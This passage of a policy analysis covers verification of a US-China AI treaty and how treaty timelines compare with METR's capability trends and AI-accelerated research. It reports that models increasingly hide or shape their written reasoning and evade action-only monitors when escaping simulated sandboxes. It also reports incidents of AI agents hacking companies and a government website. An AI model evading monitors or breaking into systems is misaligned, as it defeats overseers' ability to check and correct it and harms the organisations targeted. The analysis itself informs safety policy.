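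Other researchers expect governments to insist on methods that protect secrets. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that gaining more assurance may expose valuable information, but protecting that information leaves more doubt, which opponents at home can use to demand more inspection. Better AI makes this worse, because an inspector's software could infer far more from logs than the parties meant to reveal. How much doubt to accept is a political judgement, as it was when the superpowers haggled over inspections in the 1963 test-ban talks.

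The methods that protect secrets also have problems. Choussat and Khoja point out that a government with physical control of its chips might extract the keys the chips use to sign their reports, or alter data with a laser. Ansari thinks a treaty could accept hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, instead of requiring hardware that makes it impossible. Such hardware would be easier to build, but it would not be ready in time for a deal next year.

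Choussat and Khoja are probably right about known companies. Experienced inspectors who could read everything would be hard to deceive for long and would need no new technology. Harack and colleagues also think schemes that rely on people would be comparatively quick to set up, but they would not want an agreement to depend on such schemes alone.

Their answer about secrets is weaker. An inspector would have an up-to-date view of everything, whereas a spy gets fragments, often late. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence before publication, and it would presumably be less open with officials from Beijing. China would have even further to go, because it would have to admit American inspectors before it had admitted independent Chinese ones. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but the rules give no independent evaluator a continuing place inside an AI company, the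 analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

Hidden projects make the leakage more dangerous. An inspector who learned a better training method at an American company could pass it to a secret Chinese data centre, or the other way round, while the inspected company made no further progress. Whole-Lab Inspection could therefore help a cheater unless there is also a good count of the world's chips. Sales records show how many chips exist but not where they all are, and satellites are least reliable at detecting small sites, where a careful cheater would put the chips.

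### Which work has to come first

| Commitment | Could a rival check it today? | Work that has to come first |
|---|---|---|
| No AI decision to use nuclear weapons | Hardly at all | None that would help much; governments have to accept it unverified |
| A banned behaviour or a capability threshold | Partly, with evaluators inside the company | Access for foreign evaluators and tests that models can't recognise |
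| Advance notice of large training runs | Partly; satellites show large sites but not their work | Chip production and sales records, and a register of large data centres |
| A compute cap | Only with inspectors on site or the chips switched off | A search for smaller clusters, trained inspectors, and tested ways to tell training from other work |
| Limits on research | In known companies that open their records, but not in small hidden groups | Agreed access to companies, protection for whistleblowers, and a search for the smallest clusters |
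| A ban on superintelligence | Only as well as the cap and research limits that enforce it | Everything that those limits need |

Governments can adopt the nuclear red line and the incident channel at once because neither depends on inspection, but this also means they will learn little about inspection from either. Advance notice of large training runs would be a more useful early commitment. It limits nothing, so there would be less reason to cheat, and checking it would require the chip records and site registers that a cap would need later.

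Counting chips is the most urgent task, and it has to begin well before anyone negotiates a cap, because each year's untracked sales add to the stock that investigators will later have to trace. Research limits can't responsibly come before that search has reached small clusters, which takes two years on MIRI's timetable.

A three-month emergency deal could skip some of this and rely on inspectors in the leading companies and a rough chip count. The two governments would still need to choose the inspectors and agree on what they could read in advance, because this is hard to do during a crisis.

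Governments can do much of the preparation without committing to a limit. Harack and colleagues recommend that they track chips and build AI data centres away from military sites, so that later inspections expose less. Specialists from the United States and China are already working together. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western authors, argued that verification could widen the range of risks on which Beijing and Washington can cooperate.

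## Can treaty steps keep up with AI capabilities?

Under MIRI's draft agreement, governments would have two years to register the smallest clusters of AI chips. That is quick for a treaty, but leading AI models could change a great deal in that time. METR, the non-profit that examined research at Anthropic, measures this change by giving models tasks that people have also attempted and rating each task by how long a skilled person takes. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts.

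Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported on 20 November 2026 that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

### Counting treaty time in doublings

If the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10) and about a thousandfold in the three years between review conferences in MIRI's draft. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took five years from the start of talks to entry into force, and in that time task length would grow about a hundred-thousandfold. The last column of the table uses a slower trend, a doubling every 196 days, which METR (2026) measured for 2019 to 2025.

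| Interval | Length | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order under MIRI's draft | 30 days | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| First phase of an emergency interim deal | 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| Annual review in the 2023 compute-cap treaty | 1 year | 10 times | 3.6 times |
| New round of talks on autonomous weapons | 2 years | 100 times | 13 times |
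| From the ozone framework to the first limits on CFCs | 2.5 years | 320 times | 25 times |
| Between review conferences in MIRI's draft | 3 years | 1,000 times | 48 times |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, first talks to entry into force | 5 years | 100,000 times | 640 times |

These are all extrapolations, and the largest mean very little. A thousand times 27 hours is about 14 years of full-time work for one person, and a hundred thousand times is about 1,400 years, which is too long to time anyone on a task. The trend could also speed up or slow down long before it reaches such lengths.

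The rate also depends on the choice of tasks. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two estimates used mostly the same models. Doubling every 131 days gives about 330-fold growth in three years, a third of the headline figure. Even at the slowest of these rates, a limit that suited the models of one review conference would probably be badly out of date by the next.

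### What the time horizon leaves out

METR's tasks mostly test software engineering and research skills. In January it removed some because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring was faulty or models could easily cheat on them. It had no rigid rule for choosing the rest. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the other 26.

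METR's November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on tasks where success was a matter of judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

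This pattern may be due to how models are trained. Developers can easily use reinforcement learning to improve a model at coding or mathematics, because a computer can check the answer at once. It is much harder to reward a model for choosing a good research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. Epoch AI looked for acceleration across several measures and found it mainly in programming and mathematics, and it warned that progress in other skills might not have sped up as much.

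A tenfold increase in task length also doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that those taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This suggests that some of the earlier growth was less impressive than it looked, but not that growth is about to slow, because today's models are well past that range.

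The gap between tests and ordinary work is a bigger problem. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with data from inside AI companies. At Google, models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take people about nine minutes. At OpenAI, they do so on tasks of about 16 minutes, after an adjustment for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Extrapolations from benchmark scores had implied tasks 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the difference arises because METR measures task length by how long generally skilled programmers take, and an expert who knows the project may work up to ten times faster.

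In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) similarly found that no model met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees on tasks taken from Epoch's work.

These results raise more doubt about how capable the models are now than about whether they are improving. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on two- to four-hour research tasks doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved.

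The thousandfold figure is therefore a poor measure of how much more dangerous AI would become in three years. A system that could do hundreds of hours of well-specified coding might still be bad at deciding what to build. That skill may matter more for a treaty on superintelligence, and nobody has a good measure of how fast it is improving.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Growth could also speed up if AI systems did more of the research behind their successors. METR's report on Anthropic, published on 5 November, is the most detailed evidence that this has begun. Four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that it was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

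Anthropic's models' scores on the company's version of the Epoch index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding of no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. METR was not confident in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

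According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. Faster growth in training compute was not the cause. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but METR did not think these could explain why it had lasted. Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted it.

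Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If they were right, a twelvefold gain in individual productivity had only doubled the pace of the company's progress. They may have overestimated the gain, or other parts of the work may have sped up much less.

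Naam attributes some of the acceleration to Anthropic catching up with its rivals. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration, although they could not say how much of the gain came from AI.

Evidence from the other companies is mixed. Frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is only 17% higher, and the two periods overlap. OpenAI's researchers also said that people still came up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

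Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed an unusually high score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment.

But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both accounts could be true if the gains came after October, or if Kavukcuoglu meant only that AI helps to build new models, which it was already doing when the index showed no acceleration. The October finding is better evidence because it is based on a measurement. An executive also has a commercial reason to credit AI for faster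 releases.

There is fairly good evidence that AI is accelerating research at Anthropic, but much weaker evidence that it is doing so to the same degree across the industry. Even a steady doubling of the old pace would be serious for diplomats. In five years of talks, about as long as those on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, AI would make ten years' worth of progress at the old rate. With OpenAI's 17% speedup, it would make a little under six.

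### Why some later steps could become harder

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests AI models before release, has found that models are becoming harder to oversee. Developers commonly use one model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When AISI told recent models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, they more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions.

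The institute warned in May that oversight would probably erode unless somebody intervened. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the relevant properties have since weakened faster than they anticipated. Other methods cannot yet fully replace readable reasoning.

The trend towards less informative model logs would do little harm to a compute cap, which depends on finding chips and checking how their owners use them. It is a greater threat to bans on certain model behaviours, capability thresholds and limits on unsupervised AI research, which all require seeing what a model is doing and why. Even an inspector inside a company who could read every log would learn less about this. Campaigners for red lines on model behaviour therefore have more to lose from waiting than the usual view of these red lines as easy first steps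 suggests.

AISI's leaders described a related problem in a letter to the British prime minister, published on 30 November. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems. According to Inc. Russia, the leaders warned that mistakes missed at this stage could affect later generations of models. Companies also use their most capable models internally for months before release, so a government may learn what they can do only after a long delay.

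Some of this might be preventable. AISI plans to publish draft voluntary standards for monitoring within weeks, and governments could negotiate an early international agreement on keeping AI reasoning readable. The rule would be narrow, but it would help governments check compliance with broader ones later. Nobody knows yet how much capability developers would have to give up to keep the reasoning readable.

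### How much time does a small delay buy?

A small step might also help by slowing progress enough for governments to take the next one. Anthropic's decision to delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks gives some idea of how much time a small step might gain. The AI Futures Project, which Lifland writes for, modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, only about 5% to 7% of six weeks.

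The estimate comes from a forecasting model, so the exact number of days is only approximate. But the effect would have to be small, because Anthropic is postponing one stage of training for one model while its smaller-scale research continues and its rivals keep working as before. If a three-month interim deal were equally easy to work around, it would gain four to six days. A deal that stopped all the relevant work in every leading company could gain nearly the full three months.

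Anthropic's measure may still be worthwhile for the safety work it allows and as an example to rivals. But a delay has to cover most of the research and most of the companies to give diplomats more time, and a delay that broad is not a small step.

### Do small steps waste time?

Supporters of an early prohibition argue that small steps use up the remaining time. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait, the more likely they are to face rapid feedback loops in AI research, wider ownership of chips and a less concentrated supply chain. Any of these, or better algorithms, could make an agreement much harder to monitor.

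The argument that small steps waste time holds only if time is short and governments could use it better. Time may well be short, but it is more doubtful that governments could use it better, because an incident channel takes no time away from a treaty that neither Washington nor Beijing would have negotiated. Small steps would do more harm if they persuaded politicians that the problem was under control, or took up the time of the few officials who understand it.

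The content of the step also matters. Another year of talks about definitions would leave a year's chip sales untracked, while recording where new chips went during that year would make inspectors' later work easier.

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) makes a different case for starting small, based on company policy. Karnofsky argues that rigorous research on AI risk could take decades to mature, so companies should make rough commitments early, notice what goes wrong and revise them often, much as they release and improve their products.

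Karnofsky's approach works for a company, which can rewrite its policy in a week. Governments usually can't revise a treaty nearly that fast, and an obsolete rule may remain in force because one member wants to keep it. The approach would suit thresholds that a technical body can change, or guidelines that two governments review every few months, but not the main text of a treaty.

### Could governments act quickly after a shock?

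Supporters of preparing agreements in advance expect political will to form suddenly, after an accident or a near miss. Governments would then have little time, and could use texts, contacts and inspection plans that others had already developed. MIRI's drafters make this argument for their treaty, and people who expect a rushed response from the White House make it for an interim deal.

Last summer provided a partial test. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were the first of several incidents that companies or researchers disclosed between 21 July and 28 September 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* also lists these:

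- Meta's Muse broke into another company after a testing error gave it access to the internet.
- Google disclosed that its Gemini AI had hacked three companies in May.
- AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website. The research lab Transluce did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, but they resembled earlier activity by its agents.

These incidents helped produce the Call for Control and an agreement to set up an incident channel, but no limit on what anyone may build. This counts against the idea that any shock is enough to produce such a limit. However, none of these incidents appears to have killed anyone, and a much worse one might still lead to a limit.

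Google disclosed its incident about four months after it happened, and only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. On METR's trend, the time horizons of leading models would have more than doubled in those months. A government can't respond quickly to an accident it hasn't heard about, so a crisis plan needs to require companies to report incidents and assign officials to receive the reports.

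The plan also assumes that governments will still be able to respond after the first very serious accident. They probably would be after a blackout caused by an AI agent, but might not be after the escape of an ASI. An accident could also make rivals less cooperative, especially if each suspected the other of causing it. Setting up a trusted channel between them beforehand would help with this, because such a channel is most useful when the facts are unclear.

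### Timelines and political will

Forecasts became much more alarming after METR's report on Anthropic. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking personally, saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that his forecast is an outlier even among people who worry about such risks, most of whom think they are a few years away.

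Others expect rapid automation of research rather than a disaster by a particular date. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found that Claude could lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that research could be almost fully automated by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. AISI thinks automation could speed up progress considerably in 2027 but acknowledges that this is conjecture. A shortage of chips or data, or models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results, could slow progress.

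The diplomatic schedule looks slow compared with these dates. The UN's next Global Dialogue is in May 2027, the framework that António Guterres wants is due that November, and the new round of talks on autonomous weapons runs into late 2028. If Todd's extrapolation is right, Claude would be leading Anthropic's research before governments had agreed on general principles.

How useful each approach is depends on both the timeline and governments' willingness to act:

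| | Governments soon become willing to accept limits | Governments remain unwilling for years |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates its own research within about two years | Only agreements that governments can put into effect in weeks or months arrive in time, so prepared texts and inspectors matter most | No international limit arrives in time; company measures and domestic laws would have to provide the protection |
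| Automation takes ten years or more | There is time for a full treaty, and stopping at a few red lines could waste the opportunity | Small steps are useful if they keep chips traceable and models possible to monitor |

The argument that small steps waste time applies best in the left-hand column, where governments could be doing more. In the right-hand column, refusing a small step gains nothing unless the refusal makes governments more willing, which seems unlikely. The argument for preparing to act after a shock depends on governments moving from the right-hand column to the left while there is still time. Several incidents might push them that way over ten years, but a two-year timeline might allow only one chance, or none.

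Current politics mostly fits the right-hand column. Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, although rival AI companies supported it. Trump's remark in November about "joint guardrails" may be a sign of movement, but he has not said what the guardrails would limit.

Governments don't know when superintelligence will arrive. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 below 50%, but not far below, and argues that a plan should work whether or not superintelligence arrives that year. A plan that relies on a treaty in 2030 fails this test because the treaty could come too late. An emergency deal also fails if there is nothing to replace it when the danger turns out to be ten years away.
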